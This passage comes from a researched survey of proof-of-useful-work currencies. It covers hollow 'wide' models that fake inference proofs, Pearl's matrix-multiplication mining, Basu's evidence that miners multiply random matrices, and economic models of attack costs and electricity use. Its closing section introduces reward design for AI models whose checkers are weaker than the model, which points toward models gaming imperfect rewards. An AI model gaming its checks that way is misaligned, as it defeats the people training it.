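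Their other construction makes a model look wider. If a small model represents a token at some point as 1, 3, the false wide model represents it as 1, 3, 1, 3. Layer normalisation, a standard operation in the model, still works on the repeated numbers. It subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, and repeating the list changes neither. Here the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the short list becomes −1, 1 and the long one becomes −1, 1, −1, 1. The provider arranges the weights so that each copy passes through the model separately, and combines the copies at the end. With four copies, the main weight matrices have four times as many rows and columns. The provider can advertise them as 16 times as large, yet needs to compute only one copy.

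Neither construction requires training or changes the replies, and the proofs look exactly like those for a genuine large model. Gong and colleagues stress that the proof system is not broken, because it was never guaranteed to measure effort. Some of its supporters thought it was, and the glossaries of Ledger, which makes hardware for storing digital currencies, and CoinGecko, which publishes their prices, describe such proofs as including details of a model's size.

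The hollow provider does the opposite of the worker who multiplied random matrices instead of the bakery's matrices. It delivers the right answer for the committed job but skips most of the computation the customer thinks it is doing.

How much the provider saves depends on how often it has to produce a proof. Count the cost of serving one reply with a genuine 48-layer model as 1. The hollow model costs about 0.25. If a proof for the declared model costs 72, as with FlashProve, and customers demand one for every reply, the totals are 73 and 72.25, and the provider saves about 1%. If they demand one for every thousandth reply, the average totals are 1.072 and 0.322, and the provider saves 70%. Occasional audits, which make proofs affordable, are also what makes this kind of cheating profitable. (A provider that can charge more for a larger model gains in either case.)

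The attack works only if the weights are secret. If the advertised model is public, like Llama 4 Maverick, anyone can check that the commitment covers the published weights. For a secret model, an inspector bound to confidentiality could look for large blocks of zeros, which would expose both constructions as Gong and colleagues describe them. A provider might then find a less obvious structure, and there is no general test for whether a calculation has a shortcut. Gong and colleagues conclude that customers need additional protection that ties the proof to the work performed. Attested hardware could provide some of this protection by showing which program ran when the provider served the reply. Tests of a model's abilities may also reveal that it performs far worse than its declared size would suggest, but they would catch only crude exaggeration because ability does not rise in step with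 size.

Many customers have no reason to care how many layers a model has. If independent evaluators have tested the committed model and found that it translates contracts well, a proof that it produced a customer's translation is valuable even if some of its layers do nothing. Size matters when payment depends on it. A currency that rewarded inference by the model's declared size would also pay for layers that only multiply by zero.

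A proof that an answer came from the promised full-sized model doesn't show that the answer is correct. The model may have made up a source or mistranslated a clause, and the proof would still be valid. The proof also doesn't show that anybody wanted the answer. A worker on a network that paid for proved inference could collect rewards for a large model's replies to random words.

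## Matrix multiplication as the work: Pearl, 2025 to 2026

Running or training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying matrices. In April 2025 Komargodski and Weinstein published a protocol that turns those multiplications into the puzzle for adding blocks, without a computationally intensive proof of everything else the model did. A company that multiplies matrices for its customers anyway could earn coins from the same computation. Weinstein also co-founded Pearl Research Labs, which put the protocol into practice a year later with its currency, Pearl.

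### Adding noise and taking it out again

The worker starts with two n × n matrices, A and B, and hashes them together with the data of the block they want to add. They use this hash to generate two noise matrices of random-looking numbers, E and F, and then multiply A + E by B + F. Because the noise depends on both the block and the original matrices, the worker can't do this multiplication in advance or reuse an old one.

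The customer wants A × B, however, and the noisy product differs from it by

A × F + E × (B + F)

The worker has to calculate this difference and subtract it. If E and F were ordinary random matrices, that would take two more full-size multiplications. An honest worker would then do three times as much work as a cheat who skipped the subtraction and threw the answer away.

Komargodski and Weinstein avoid this by using noise of low rank. Each noise matrix is the product of a tall matrix with only r columns and a wide one with only r rows. With the bakery's matrices from the first section, and r = 1, the noise might be

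E = [1; 2] × [1 3] = [1 3; 2 6], F = [2; 1] × [1 1] = [2 2; 1 1]

Adding it gives [3 4; 2 9] and [6 3; 3 6], whose product is [30 33; 39 60]. Subtracting the difference, [20 26; 33 45], leaves [10 7; 6 15], the right amounts of flour and butter.

Low rank saves nothing on matrices this small, but it saves a lot on the ones in language models. Suppose n is 8,192 and r is 64. The main multiplication takes n³, or about 550 billion, multiplications of single numbers. Multiplying a full matrix by a narrow one takes only n²r, or about 4.3 billion. The worker needs two products of that size to build the noise and four to work out the difference, so the extra work as a share of the main multiplication is

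6n²r ÷ n³ = 6r/n

Here that is about 4.7%. If n doubles and r stays the same, the share halves, so it approaches zero as the matrices grow.

### Hashing the running totals

Noise that takes little computation also allows a shortcut. A worker could set A and B to zero, leaving only E × F, and use the narrow matrices to get the final result with less than 1% of the usual work. A hash of that result would therefore be poor evidence that the worker had done the full computation.

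Komargodski and Weinstein hash the intermediate results instead. Software usually multiplies large matrices in square tiles, here 64 numbers wide, and builds up each tile of the answer as a running total. The worker hashes the total at each step, and any hash below the target wins the block. With n = 8,192, the answer has 128 × 128 tiles and each takes 128 steps, so one multiplication gives the worker about 2.1 million chances to win. In the bakery example, where tiles are one number wide, the first entry's total is 3 × 6 = 18 after the first step and 18 + 4 × 3 = 30 after the second. Each of these totals is one chance to win, and the full multiplication gives eight.

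The worker who chose zeros now needs every running total too. The shortcut through the narrow matrices takes about n²r multiplications for each of the n/r stages, and

(n/r) × n²r = n³

so it saves nothing. Komargodski and Weinstein conjecture that no other method does substantially better. They haven't proved this, and they list a scheme based on better-studied assumptions as an open problem. There are methods that would need fewer operations on enormous matrices, but they are too slow or need too much memory at realistic sizes. If somebody did find a practical shortcut, they could mine with less computation than companies that actually need the products, and those companies would earn few of the coins.

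The design otherwise handles many of the difficulties that Merlina and colleagues described. The network can adjust the target without changing anybody's job. Switching to a new block partway through a multiplication wastes little work, because every running total is a separate chance to meet the target. The computation uses the block's data without changing the customer's answer. A verifier checks a block by recomputing the winning tile, which is a tiny part of the work. A customer who doesn't want to reveal the underlying data could have the worker supply a zero-knowledge proof instead.

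### What the mining costs in practice

In a 2026 conference paper, Komargodski and Weinstein timed the protocol on five multiplications from two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. With mining, the multiplications ran between 7.8% and 34.3% slower than with cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix multiplication software. Counting operations as above would predict a slowdown of only 2% to 4%, but that count leaves out the hashing and the time it takes to move numbers to and from memory.

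They also compared their code with the routine in vLLM, the program for serving models that appeared in the FlashProve tests. Their code ranged from 22.2% slower to 32.3% faster. Mining can still have overhead where their code was faster, because a company could switch to a faster routine without mining. The comparison with cuBLAS is therefore a better guide to how much mining slows matrix multiplication. The slowdown for a whole AI service would be smaller, because a service does other things besides multiply matrices.

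The protocol works with whole numbers, while many AI models calculate with fractional ones. Komargodski and Weinstein sketch a different kind of noise that might help. The worker multiplies A by a random rotation and B by the reverse rotation. The rotations cancel in the final product but not in the running totals, so the worker would not need to subtract the noise afterward. This works only if A and B have high rank, which rules out all-zero matrices, and its security depends on another unproven conjecture.

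### Any two matrices will do

Workers choose the matrices A and B themselves. This would have broken most of the earlier designs, because a worker could have picked an easy problem, such as a travelling salesman problem with all the cities on a circle. The protocol's main achievement is that its noise makes every choice equally hard.

The noise makes matrices of zeros as hard to multiply as a customer's matrices, but it also makes them as good for winning the lottery. Basu points out that the hash gives every tile the same chance of winning, whatever went into the matrices, so the lottery cannot favour useful work. Any preference for useful matrices would have to come from another rule.

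Basu therefore proposes that projects declare whether their network enforces usefulness, merely permits it ("enabled usefulness" in his terms), or, like Bitcoin's, has no claim to it. He classes Pearl as permitting usefulness and Filecoin as enforcing it. Filecoin fits that category poorly, because its storage proofs also accept useless data. Primecoin is a better example, because no one can add a block without finding a chain of primes, although hardly anyone wanted those chains.

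When a network permits useful work but doesn't require it, only some miners have a reason to do it. A company with AI customers can earn both customer fees and coins. A miner without customers will multiply random numbers instead, because running a model would earn nothing extra and, Basu estimates, slow mining by 10% to 30%.

### Launch and the discounted endpoint

Pearl's main network started on 27 April 2026, according to *What is Pearl?* (2026) by Alphamine Tech, which develops the most popular mining program. On 15 May, Together AI (2026), a company that sells access to AI models, announced an exclusive partnership. It began offering a version of Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model at more than 25% off, expecting to recover the discount from the future value of the coins it mined. Together AI's *Gemma-4-31B-it-Pearl* lists the price as $0.28 per million input tokens and $0.86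 per million output tokens.

The announcement said Pearl let every GPU cycle spent on AI produce coins "at no additional cost", but Komargodski and Weinstein's own timings contradict the claim about cost. Still, the endpoint matched what the protocol's designers had in mind, since it processed prompts from real customers and produced coins as a by-product.

Other people could mine this way too. OpenJarvis' *Pearl Mining* explains how to do it by running a language model with Pearl's vLLM-based software on one's own Nvidia H100 or H200, both expensive data-centre cards. Spheron's *How to Run a Pearl Research Node on GPU Cloud* (2026) notes that the official program excluded the A100, an older data-centre card, and even the fastest gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and 5090.

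Alphamine Tech's program, alpha-miner, also ran on gaming cards. Its first public version came out on the day of the Together AI announcement, and people began renting cards by the hour to mine. The rush quickly reduced miners' profits. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026) reported that estimated daily revenue from an RTX 5090 had fallen from $33.80 to $17.19. In *Pearl (PRL)* (2026), Philpot, the marketing director of a Bitcoin mining company, found the protocol sound but concluded that most of the mining was work that no customer had bought.

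### What Basu measured

To measure how much of Pearl's computation was useful, Basu collected data at the end of May from AlphaPool, a pool in which miners combine their computing power and share the rewards. AlphaPool had about 21% of the network's capacity, or 5.08 of 24 exahashes per second. Basu looked at 8,012 machines belonging to its 15 most active miners and used the machines' speed to estimate which cards they had. He concluded that all of them could run an AI model.

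He then searched the alpha-miner program file for readable text. He found 4,803 pieces of text related to mining and none from the usual AI software. One of them, "matrix_seed", suggested the program generates its matrices from a random starting number. The running program used only 2.7 to 3.7 gigabytes of the card's memory. Basu would have expected 16 to 40 gigabytes for a language model with matrices of that size.

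To test the network's rules directly, he wrote a mining program that used only random matrices. AlphaPool accepted 44 of its shares, which are partial solutions that a pool uses to measure each miner's contribution. Three came from an Nvidia RTX 3090 and 41 from an AMD card that ran for 22 minutes. He expected this, because Pearl's reference code also fills its matrices with random numbers. The network checks that the entries are whole numbers from −64 to 64 and match the worker's commitment, that the calculation is correct and that the hash is low enough, but it doesn't check where the entries came from.

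Basu used the network's total speed to estimate that the network was equivalent to 320,000 RTX 3090 cards drawing 112 megawatts, and concluded that it produced "zero useful AI computation".

The mining also affected people who wanted the cards for other purposes. On vast.ai, a marketplace for renting GPUs, the price of cheaper cards rose by 38%, and the share in use rose from 57% to 94%. Basu cites a video in which a miner described moving five RTX 5090s from an AI rental service to Pearl, believing they were now doing useful work for AI. If alpha-miner works as Basu thinks, the cards stopped doing useful AI work when the miner moved them to Pearl.

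### Random numbers that look like a model's weights

One could try to recognise useless matrices by their contents. Alpha-miner's random numbers are spread evenly between −64 and 64, so about 22% are more than 50 from zero, while an AI model's weights cluster around zero. In Basu's simulated weights, which he based on published research, only 0.8% were more than 50 from zero.

A standard measure of the difference is kurtosis, which shows how much of a set of numbers' spread comes from extreme values:

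kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ ÷ (average of (x − mean)²)²

Kurtosis is about 1.8 for evenly spread numbers and 3 for a bell curve. Basu's random matrices scored 1.79 and his simulated weights 3.33, so a blockchain network could easily reject the random matrices. But a miner can instead draw numbers from a bell curve and cut off any beyond 64, which takes almost no extra work. Matrices that Basu made this way scored 2.97.

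The network could require a closer match, since matrices with millions of entries allow a very precise measurement. A miner could then mix bell curves of different widths until the score came to 3.33. Any published test of this kind gives miners a target, and a strict one might reject a real customer whose matrices are unusual. A miner could also download the weights of a public model and multiply them by invented inputs, which would give a product nobody wants. The weights would pass every test of realism because they are real. They would also pass a check for a signature from the company that trained them, another remedy that Basu considers.

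### How far the evidence reaches

Pearl undoubtedly rewards miners for multiplying random matrices. This follows from the published protocol, Pearl's own code does it, and Basu's accepted shares confirm it. It is less certain how many miners were multiplying random matrices in May 2026.

The search for text in alpha-miner is indirect evidence, as Basu acknowledges, because developers can remove or disguise text in a program. The low memory use supports his reading, though a very small model would also use little memory. The pool's data gives each machine's speed but not what it computed, so the conclusion also assumes that these machines ran alpha-miner or something like it.

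The hardware data support Basu's argument more strongly than he claims. Apparently none of the machines ran an AI model. Basu stresses that all of them could have, and blames the software and incentives. But only about 4% were as fast as an H100, and Pearl's official program for mining through inference didn't run on slower cards. Most of the other machines probably had no ready-made way to combine mining with inference.

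His sample is also smaller than the 21% figure suggests, because 21% is the whole pool's share of the network. The speeds in his classification add up to roughly 1.2 exahashes per second for the 8,012 machines, or about 5% of the network. Those machines were not a random sample of the network either. Philpot reports that Pearl had its own pool, which charged a 20% fee and accepted only H100 and H200 cards. If anyone was mining through real inference, they were more likely to be there than in AlphaPool.

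Together AI is the clearest exception. Basu dismisses its endpoint as "financial arbitrage", saying the company runs the model separately from the mining network and uses coins to lower the price. But Weinstein says in Together AI's announcement that the endpoint generates coins in parallel with its output. Basu's data from AlphaPool can't show which account is right. "Zero" is therefore too strong for the network as a whole, and "almost none of the mining he could observe" would be fairer. Basu also proposes a waste score, the share of the energy cost that the useful output fails to cover, and gives Pearl 1.0, the same as Bitcoin. This score adds no evidence, because it rests on the assumption that the useful output was worth nothing.

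Basu estimated the 320,000 cards by dividing the network's speed by about 75 terahashes per second, the low end of his range for an RTX 3090. The machines in his sample averaged about 150, so if the rest of the network was similar, it had closer to 160,000 machines. The power estimate is 320,000 times 350 watts, but newer cards do more work per watt.

The study gives contradictory returns from mining on a rented RTX 3090, −72% and −1%, because it prices the coin at $0.21 in one calculation and $0.76 in the other. The mining pool Kryptex (2026) listed the coin at $0.759 on 3 June, so −1% fits the market at the time. The lower price may be left over from an earlier draft, or it may belong to a different coin that, Philpot warns, price sites list under the same abbreviation.

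Basu lost 83% in his own session with alpha-miner, a much worse result than −1%. He spent about $5.70 on rented RTX 3090s over about eight hours and received 1.2477 coins, worth $0.95 at the higher price, although the pool may not have paid out everything he had earned.

The study also assumes 800 blocks a day, or one every 108 seconds. Kryptex reported one every 136 seconds in early June, or 635 a day. By November the interval was 194 seconds, or 445 blocks a day. The block counts in MiningBoard's *Pearl PRL*, from about early June, and *PearlHash*, from mid-November, imply nearly the same average for the months between. Blocks arrive too quickly while new machines are joining, so 800 may have been right for a few days in May. Basu used the 800 figure to show that miners as a group roughly broke even, with $1.63 million a day in rewards and $1.54 million in costs. At 445 blocks a day, they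 would have received only about $0.9 million.

He dates Pearl's launch to about March, a month too early, and attributes a first, gradual rise in the use of rented cards to it. Any part of that rise before 27 April must have had another cause. The second increase is much better evidence. The price of an RTX 3090 had been steady at about $0.15 an hour for six months, and then nearly doubled in the two weeks after alpha-miner came out. (A table in the same study gives the increase for this card as 31%, apparently for a different period.)

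To separate Pearl's effect from general growth in AI demand, Basu subtracted the 15% rise in the price of data-centre cards from the 38% rise for cheaper ones and attributed the remaining 23 percentage points to Pearl. For about 2,000 machines at $0.15 an hour, a 23% increase comes to roughly $600,000 a year. The method assumes that both prices would otherwise have risen equally, and the annual figure assumes that a jump measured over a few weeks would last. Basu calls the whole amount a deadweight loss, a loss that benefits no one, but much of it went to the owners of the cards. The loss to society was the electricity used and the research that people gave up because they could no longer afford the machines.

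### The network after the study

Pearl Research Labs does not appear to have published a reply. Tom's Hardware's June article on the study, *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*, includes no response from the company. Komargodski and Weinstein don't mention the study in their conference paper, though they may have finished the paper before the study came out.

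A network upgrade that month broadened the useful work Pearl could accept. Lord of Pearls' *PEARL's MoE Hard Fork Explained* (2026), from a site that sells the coin, describes new block certificates for mixture-of-experts models. The certificates made Pearl compatible with more of the models that companies serve, but didn't require miners to run any of them.

Together AI withdrew its discounted endpoint on 27 August, a little over three months after announcing it. Together AI's *Deprecations* gives no reason. The withdrawal is weak evidence that the experiment had failed, because the company removed the ordinary version of the same model from the same service less than three weeks later. None of the company's pages on the endpoint includes the amount of text it processed, so no one outside the two companies can calculate what share of Pearl's computation it accounted for.

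Mining continued to grow. Kryptex's *PRL mining pool* (2026) listed the network's capacity as 45.52 exahashes per second on 19 July. By mid-November, MiningBoard listed it as 83.66, about three and a half times Basu's figure. The coin was then worth $1.54, and the network produced 445 blocks a day at about 2,175 coins per block, so miners received roughly $1.5 million a day. By then, MiningBoard also listed Nockchain, which had planned to switch from cryptographic proofs to matrix multiplication, as using the same algorithm.

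MiningBoard estimates that one version of the H100 could earn $10.83 a day after electricity by mining Pearl, or up to $27.68 if rented out for AI. An RTX 4090 could earn $2.80 from mining or $7.82 from AI. If these estimates are right, an owner who can find AI customers would earn more by serving them first, and mining alone makes sense mainly for cards that would otherwise be idle. Some of Pearl's capacity may always have come from such cards. Philpot quotes a GPU salesman who thought Pearl was best suited to cards that few people want to rent because they lack the fast networking that large AI jobs need. Mining on these cards displaces little research, but it still uses electricity for multiplications that nobody needs.

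Pearl's white paper proposes bringing in customers through compute contracts recorded on the chain, an approach Basu also considers among his remedies. Customers would submit their own matrices and pay to have them multiplied, and the network could give these jobs a larger reward. This would supply the job binding that Pearl lacks, but it would also make self-dealing profitable if the extra reward were large enough.

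## The dispute over who pays for useful work and whether anyone wanted it, 2025 to 2026

A Bitcoin miner earns only block rewards and transaction fees. Customers also pay a Pearl miner who runs AI models for them, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers disagreed about how this second income affects the network's safety, the price of AI and electricity use.

### Paid to attack

A hash miner recovers the cost of its electricity only if the rest of the network accepts its blocks, so someone who attacks Bitcoin and fails loses that money. Useful work seems to weaken this deterrent, because customers pay for it whether or not the network accepts the miner's block.

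In an online discussion that began with a comment from fruitworks, the user nullc illustrated the objection with numbers. If mining uses $5 of energy and produces $5 worth of useful work, an attacker can sell the work and attack for free. If the energy costs $6, the network's security depends on the remaining $1, and the other $5 adds little, nullc argued. Someone replied that a network could give miners something to lose by delaying their rewards.

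Another version of the objection concerns hardware. *New paper on Proof of Usable Work*, a post on a forum for Bitcoin developers, argues that miners protect a currency when their equipment has no better use. Bitcoin's specialised machines are worth little without Bitcoin, so their owners would lose money by wrecking it. Owners of graphics cards could attack a currency and then go back to serving AI customers. The post still considers mining by matrix multiplication a potential threat to Bitcoin's dominance. It argues that a currency mined this way would be safe if enough AI computation went into mining it to make an attack cost more than the attacker could steal.

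Dikshit, Emami and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined more than 50 designs and built an economic model of miners' incentives, the reuse of solutions and the outside value of the work. They concluded that economic and social usefulness "do not contribute to the security budget", the money that makes attacks expensive. This claim is milder than nullc's first one, since work that adds no protection could still be harmless. They recommended, among other things, adjusting mining difficulty to the usefulness of the work. That would require a network to recognise useful work, which Pearl cannot do.

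### Three uses for a graphics card

Pass, a computer scientist then consulting for Pearl Research Labs, published a reply in June 2026. He has an interest in the answer, but his argument is a mathematical model that anyone can check.

In the model, the owner of a graphics card can mine, sell AI inference, or do both at once, which Pass calls duplex work. Doing both has two overheads. The first, α, is the number of duplex operations it takes to produce as much inference as one ordinary inference operation. The second, γ, is the number it takes to produce as much mining as one operation that only mines. If both are 1.3, a duplex operation yields 1/1.3, or about 0.77, units of each, for a total of 1.54. (Hashrate Index describes Pearl's pitch as "2-for-1".)

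If the two yields add up to less than 1, owners do better by dividing their time between mining and inference. Nobody then does duplex work, and the currency behaves like Bitcoin. Pass calls this case Bitconia.

If duplex work is efficient enough, the outcome depends on the token-inference ratio:

θ = dollar value of block rewards ÷ customers' spending on inference

When θ is below α − 1, the rewards are too small to cover the overhead of the whole inference market. Companies take up mining until the rewards just cover their additional costs. The rest keep selling ordinary inference, and the price of inference stays at cost. This case is called Fortessia because the same rewards buy more mining power than they would in Bitconia.

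Above α − 1, every company that sells inference also mines, and competition forces them to pass part of the reward on to customers. In this case, Duplexia, the price of inference is

price = cost × α ÷ (1 + θ)

If θ rises above 1/(γ − 1), the rewards are so large that people also mine without selling anything, and the price stops falling. With both overheads at 1.3, the thresholds are 0.3 and about 3.33:

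| Rewards ÷ inference spending | Who mines | Price of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Some companies with customers | Equal to cost |
| 0.3 to 3.33 | All companies with customers | Between 100% and 30% of cost |
| Above 3.33 | All companies with customers, and miners without any | 30% of cost |

At a ratio of 0.5, for example, inference sells for 1.3/1.5, or about 87%, of what it costs to produce.

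### What an attack costs

Suppose the block reward is $100, customers spend $200 on inference in the time it takes to add a block, and each operation costs $1. The ratio of reward to spending is 0.5. Companies can afford 300 duplex operations, which produce about 231 units of inference and 231 units of mining.

To mine half as much as the whole network, an attacker needs 150 operations. These cost $150, but the attacker sells the inference for $100, so the attack costs $50. In a hash currency with the same reward, miners can afford 100 operations, and the attacker needs 50, which also cost $50.

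Customers pay two-thirds of every miner's expenses, including the attacker's, which has attracted so much mining that the attacker needs three times as many operations. Pass proves that the attacker's cost is exactly half the value of the block reward in all three regimes. The currency in nullc's first example could not last, because anyone could collect its rewards at no cost. Companies would keep joining until the price of the useful work fell or each miner's share of the reward became too small to cover the overhead.

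This counters the claim that attacks are free but supports what Dikshit and colleagues found. It also fits nullc's second example, in which security depends only on the part of the cost that customers don't cover. Hull and Sattath (2026) conclude in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* that a network cannot replace the block reward with its customers' money. Halving the reward halves the cost of an attack, however useful the work is.

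Pass does find one indirect benefit. If cheaper inference leads customers to spend more in total, and the value of the coins paid out stays in proportion to that spending, the reward becomes more valuable and an attack more expensive. He justifies the fixed proportion by assuming that people pay for inference with the coin and that it circulates at a steady rate. Together AI listed its prices for the Pearl endpoint in dollars, so its sales did not necessarily create demand for the coin.

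The theorem also assumes that the attacker earns no block rewards because the attack either stops the network or makes the coin worthless. If attackers could sell their rewards at full price, attacking Bitcoin would be free too. The calculation also covers only running costs, so it doesn't address the objection about hardware. Pass estimates that Bitcoin's mining machines are worth about $20 billion and miners' own bitcoins about $50 billion, and a successful attack could destroy much of both. Graphics cards would keep their value for other work, and an attacker in Fortessia could redirect cards already serving AI customers outside the network. But taking thousands of cards away from customers would be costly and hard to hide, whereas someone could stockpile Bitcoin machines unnoticed.

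### Pearl in the model

Pass's illustrations use an inference market of $30 billion a year, a figure he chose only as an example. In mid-November 2026, Pearl's miners received about $1.5 million a day, or roughly $550 million a year. That gives a ratio of just under 0.02. (Basu's estimate of $1.6 million a day for late May gives almost the same result.)

This is far below the first threshold with an overhead of 1.3, and still below it with an overhead of 1.078, which corresponds to the smallest slowdown that Komargodski and Weinstein measured. Pearl should therefore be in Fortessia, with companies that have AI customers doing all the mining and using about 6% of the world's inference to do it. Yet almost all the mining that Basu could observe served no customer.

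The result changes if the ratio counts only inference sold through Pearl. Nobody has published how much that is, but customers would have to spend at least $450,000 a day to keep the ratio below 3.33. At the $0.86 per million output tokens that Together AI charged, that would buy about 520 billion tokens, 130 times the amount io.net says it processes. Pearl's best-known source of customers was a single discounted endpoint, which closed in August. The narrower ratio is therefore almost certainly above 3.33, where the model predicts mining without customers. The exact threshold depends on γ. Basu's estimate that running a model slows mining by 10% to 30% would put it between 9 and 2.3, and even at 9, customers would have to spend about $167,000 a day.

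Pass considered a ratio above 3.33 "extreme and unlikely" because he compared rewards with the whole inference market. This comparison depends on his model's assumption that customers will buy from any miner who offers the going price. He acknowledged that real miners would have to find customers, build infrastructure and earn a reputation, but left these obstacles for future work.

A miner without customers does better with random matrices, whatever the ratio is. The model describes how companies with customers would behave, but most of Pearl's observed miners had no customers.

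Their earnings support this explanation. In Fortessia, a company earns 77 cents from customers on each operation that costs it $1, so it needs only 23 cents from mining. Each operation yields 0.77 units of mining, so the company needs 30 cents a unit. A miner without customers would receive the same 30 cents for a unit that costs $1 to produce, a loss of 70%, and would soon give up. But Basu's more plausible estimate of the loss on a rented RTX 3090 was 1%. Companies with customers were apparently doing too little mining to drive out miners without them.

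This gap also revives the objection about paid attackers. If honest miners pay $1 per unit of mining and a company with customers pays 30 cents, the company can match half the network's mining for 15% of the block reward instead of 50%. At Pearl's November rewards, that is about $225,000 a day instead of $750,000. The company would first need inference sales of about $750,000 a day, so only a large provider could do it, and such a provider would have a reputation to lose. In Pass's model, other companies would already have started mining and removed the advantage, but on Pearl they had not.

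In July 2026, Demirel found more generally that selling useful output can weaken security, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. In his model, the effect depends on demand and on how unequally miners can recover their costs if their version of the record loses.

### Cheaper inference and more electricity

Komargodski and Weinstein argue that their method nearly eliminates the energy waste of Bitcoin mining. Hull and Sattath tested that claim with a model of the market for the useful work, developed independently of Pass's model. They found that useful mining can increase total electricity use, because the block reward makes the work cheaper and people buy more of it.

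In their example, customers buy one unit of computation for $1 and a hash currency pays its miners 25 cents. All of the money goes on electricity, for a total of $1.25. The currency then switches to useful work. Competition passes the 25 cents on to customers, the price falls to 83 cents, and customers buy 1.5 units. Electricity use rises 20%, to $1.50, even though nobody computes hashes anymore.

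The increase is so large because demand in the example is very elastic. At the original price, a 1% discount raises sales by 3%. If a 1% discount raised sales by less than 1%, electricity use would fall after the switch, but by less than hashing had used, because the reward would still pay for some computation that customers would not have bought at full price.

No one has estimated the price elasticity of demand for matrix multiplication itself. Hull and Sattath cite 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013, but more recent studies of cloud computing mostly find values between about 0.5 and 0.94. If AI customers behave like the cloud customers in those recent studies, the switch would save some electricity. Pass, however, expects demand for AI to be elastic because lower prices make new uses worthwhile.

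Higher electricity use does not necessarily leave people worse off. In the example, customers gain about 21 cents in value, not counting damage from emissions. Pass also finds that for a given block reward, Duplexia is always better for society than Bitcoin, because the same money also produces inference. But if the reward grows with spending on inference, Duplexia is better only up to a point. At an elasticity of 2, for instance, its advantage disappears once rewards exceed inference spending.

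Overhead, the extra work of making computation provable, could eliminate any electricity savings from Pearl. When the reward is small compared with the inference market, as in Fortessia, miners spend all of it on overhead. Customers get no discount, and Hull and Sattath show that electricity use is exactly the same as with hashing. Pearl's rewards are about 2% of Pass's illustrative market. Finding a customer for every Pearl miner would therefore save no electricity compared with a hash currency that paid the same reward, unless the overhead for a complete AI service is below 2%. The network would have more mining power, but the people who buy its coins would be paying for noise matrices and hashes instead of hashes alone.

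Primecoin cannot cause this kind of increase, because nobody buys prime chains and so there is no price to lower.

### When a few companies have the customers

Pass treats every miner as too small to affect the market. In *Proof of Work With External Utilities*, Bar-On, Komargodski and Weinstein (2025) instead study a limited number of miners with different access to customers. They describe paid outside work as coupons that reduce the cost of mining. If the value of the block reward rises in proportion to the network's total work, each miner does as much work as it has coupons for, plus the amount it would have done without them.

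Suppose ten miners would each do 10 units of work without coupons. If one gets 100 coupons, it does 110 of the network's 200 units and controls 55% of the mining. If the ten share the coupons equally, each does 20 units and controls 10%. Outside work can therefore concentrate control of the mining or spread it out, depending on which miners have the customers.

Bar-On and colleagues are optimistic because many organisations use AI, and companies with useful work have little reason to sell their coupons cheaply. They use the number of H100 cards Nvidia shipped to each technology company in 2023 as a proxy for access to such work. This is weak evidence about mining, since a company can own many cards and have no interest in a new currency. Pass thinks the difficulty of finding customers may lead miners to gather around large inference providers, much as Bitcoin miners join pools. Pearl's exclusive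 partnership with Together AI was an early step in that direction.

Bar-On and colleagues also conclude that miners should save their coupons and use them all in one block. In a simple case with ten coupons, their formulas give a profit of 36 if the miner uses five in each of two blocks, and 61 if it uses all ten in one. (They give the gain as n²/2 for n coupons, but their own equations imply n²/4, or 25 here.)

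The gain comes from an unrealistic feature of the formula. If its two terms represent computing costs and outside income, as Bar-On and colleagues say they roughly do, the same ten coupons bring in 60 when the miner divides them and 110 when it saves them. A real customer would pay the same for a job in either block, and someone waiting for a chatbot's reply might not pay at all if the company held the job back. The concentration result is more convincing because it assumes only that miners with more paid work mine more, which is plausible.

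### Destroying part of every payment

Demirel's argument explains why a bonus for paid orders, like the one in Pearl's white paper, is so hard to get right.

A coalition with a hundred accounts, some posing as buyers and others as workers, could pass the same $1,000 back and forth a hundred times. The record would show $100,000 in sales, but the coalition would still have its $1,000. Demirel calls such payments recoverable transfers and proves that any calculation of the network's security must exclude them from an attacker's costs.

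A network might look for suspicious patterns, such as money that keeps returning to the same account. But the coalition can open more accounts and copy the orders, amounts and timing of genuine buyers. Demirel's proof that receipts cannot establish outside demand is based on this ability to imitate buyers. He also calculates a minimum cost for evading one class of tests meant to trace where orders came from. Such tests can make imitation more expensive, but passing them does not prove that an order is real.

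The proof assumes that participants can create new names for free and that the network has no evidence beyond what they do on it. A company register, an identity check or a court-enforceable contract would provide outside evidence, but someone would have to judge it, as Filecoin's allocators did, and people could no longer join without permission.

Demirel's other main result assumes that an open network must keep running even when nobody orders anything. Miners must then be able to add blocks without customers, so the basic rule for choosing who adds the next block cannot depend on demand. Paid orders can improve a miner's chances only by a limited amount. This makes Pearl's acceptance of random matrices look less like an oversight, because a network that rejected them would need some other way to continue when jobs ran out. Demirel notes that his evidence from working systems consists of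 one audit, of Pearl, and one case in which people farmed a reward programme. The claim that fake demand could corrupt the choice of who adds blocks is so far only a prediction of his model.

His remedy is a tax that destroys part of every payment. At 5%, the coalition loses $50 the first time it moves its $1,000. After a hundred payments it has about $6 left and has recorded less than $20,000 in sales. The network still has no way to check whether any of the buyers were real, but every $100 on record cost somebody $5. The destroyed money protects the network in the same way as the electricity that Bitcoin miners use.

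The loss is not quite complete, because destroying coins makes the remaining ones scarcer and so benefits their holders. A coalition that owned a tenth of all coins might recover about a tenth of its tax this way.

Honest buyers pay the tax too. When a buyer spends $100, the network destroys $5 and the worker receives $95. If the network then paid the worker an $8 bonus, a coalition that traded with itself would make $3 on every $100 order. It might have no additional computing costs, since it could use matrices it would multiply for mining anyway. The bonus is safe only if it is no larger than the tax, but then a real buyer and worker together gain nothing from it. A bonus that paid for a 25% discount like Together AI's would need a tax at least as large on the same sale.

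## Rewards for AI models when the checker is weaker than the model

AI laboratories have much the same problem as networks that pay for useful work. They want a model to produce what people need, but they can reward only what a person or program can check, and the model may be better at the work than its checker.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scoring program gives each attempt a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. For a mathematics problem, the program can compare the final answer with the known one. For code, it usually runs unit tests, which call the code with chosen inputs and check the outputs. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward can be imperfect but must be reliable enough that pursuing it improves the real task. Even comparing mathematical answers can fail if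 a model writes a correct answer in an unexpected format.

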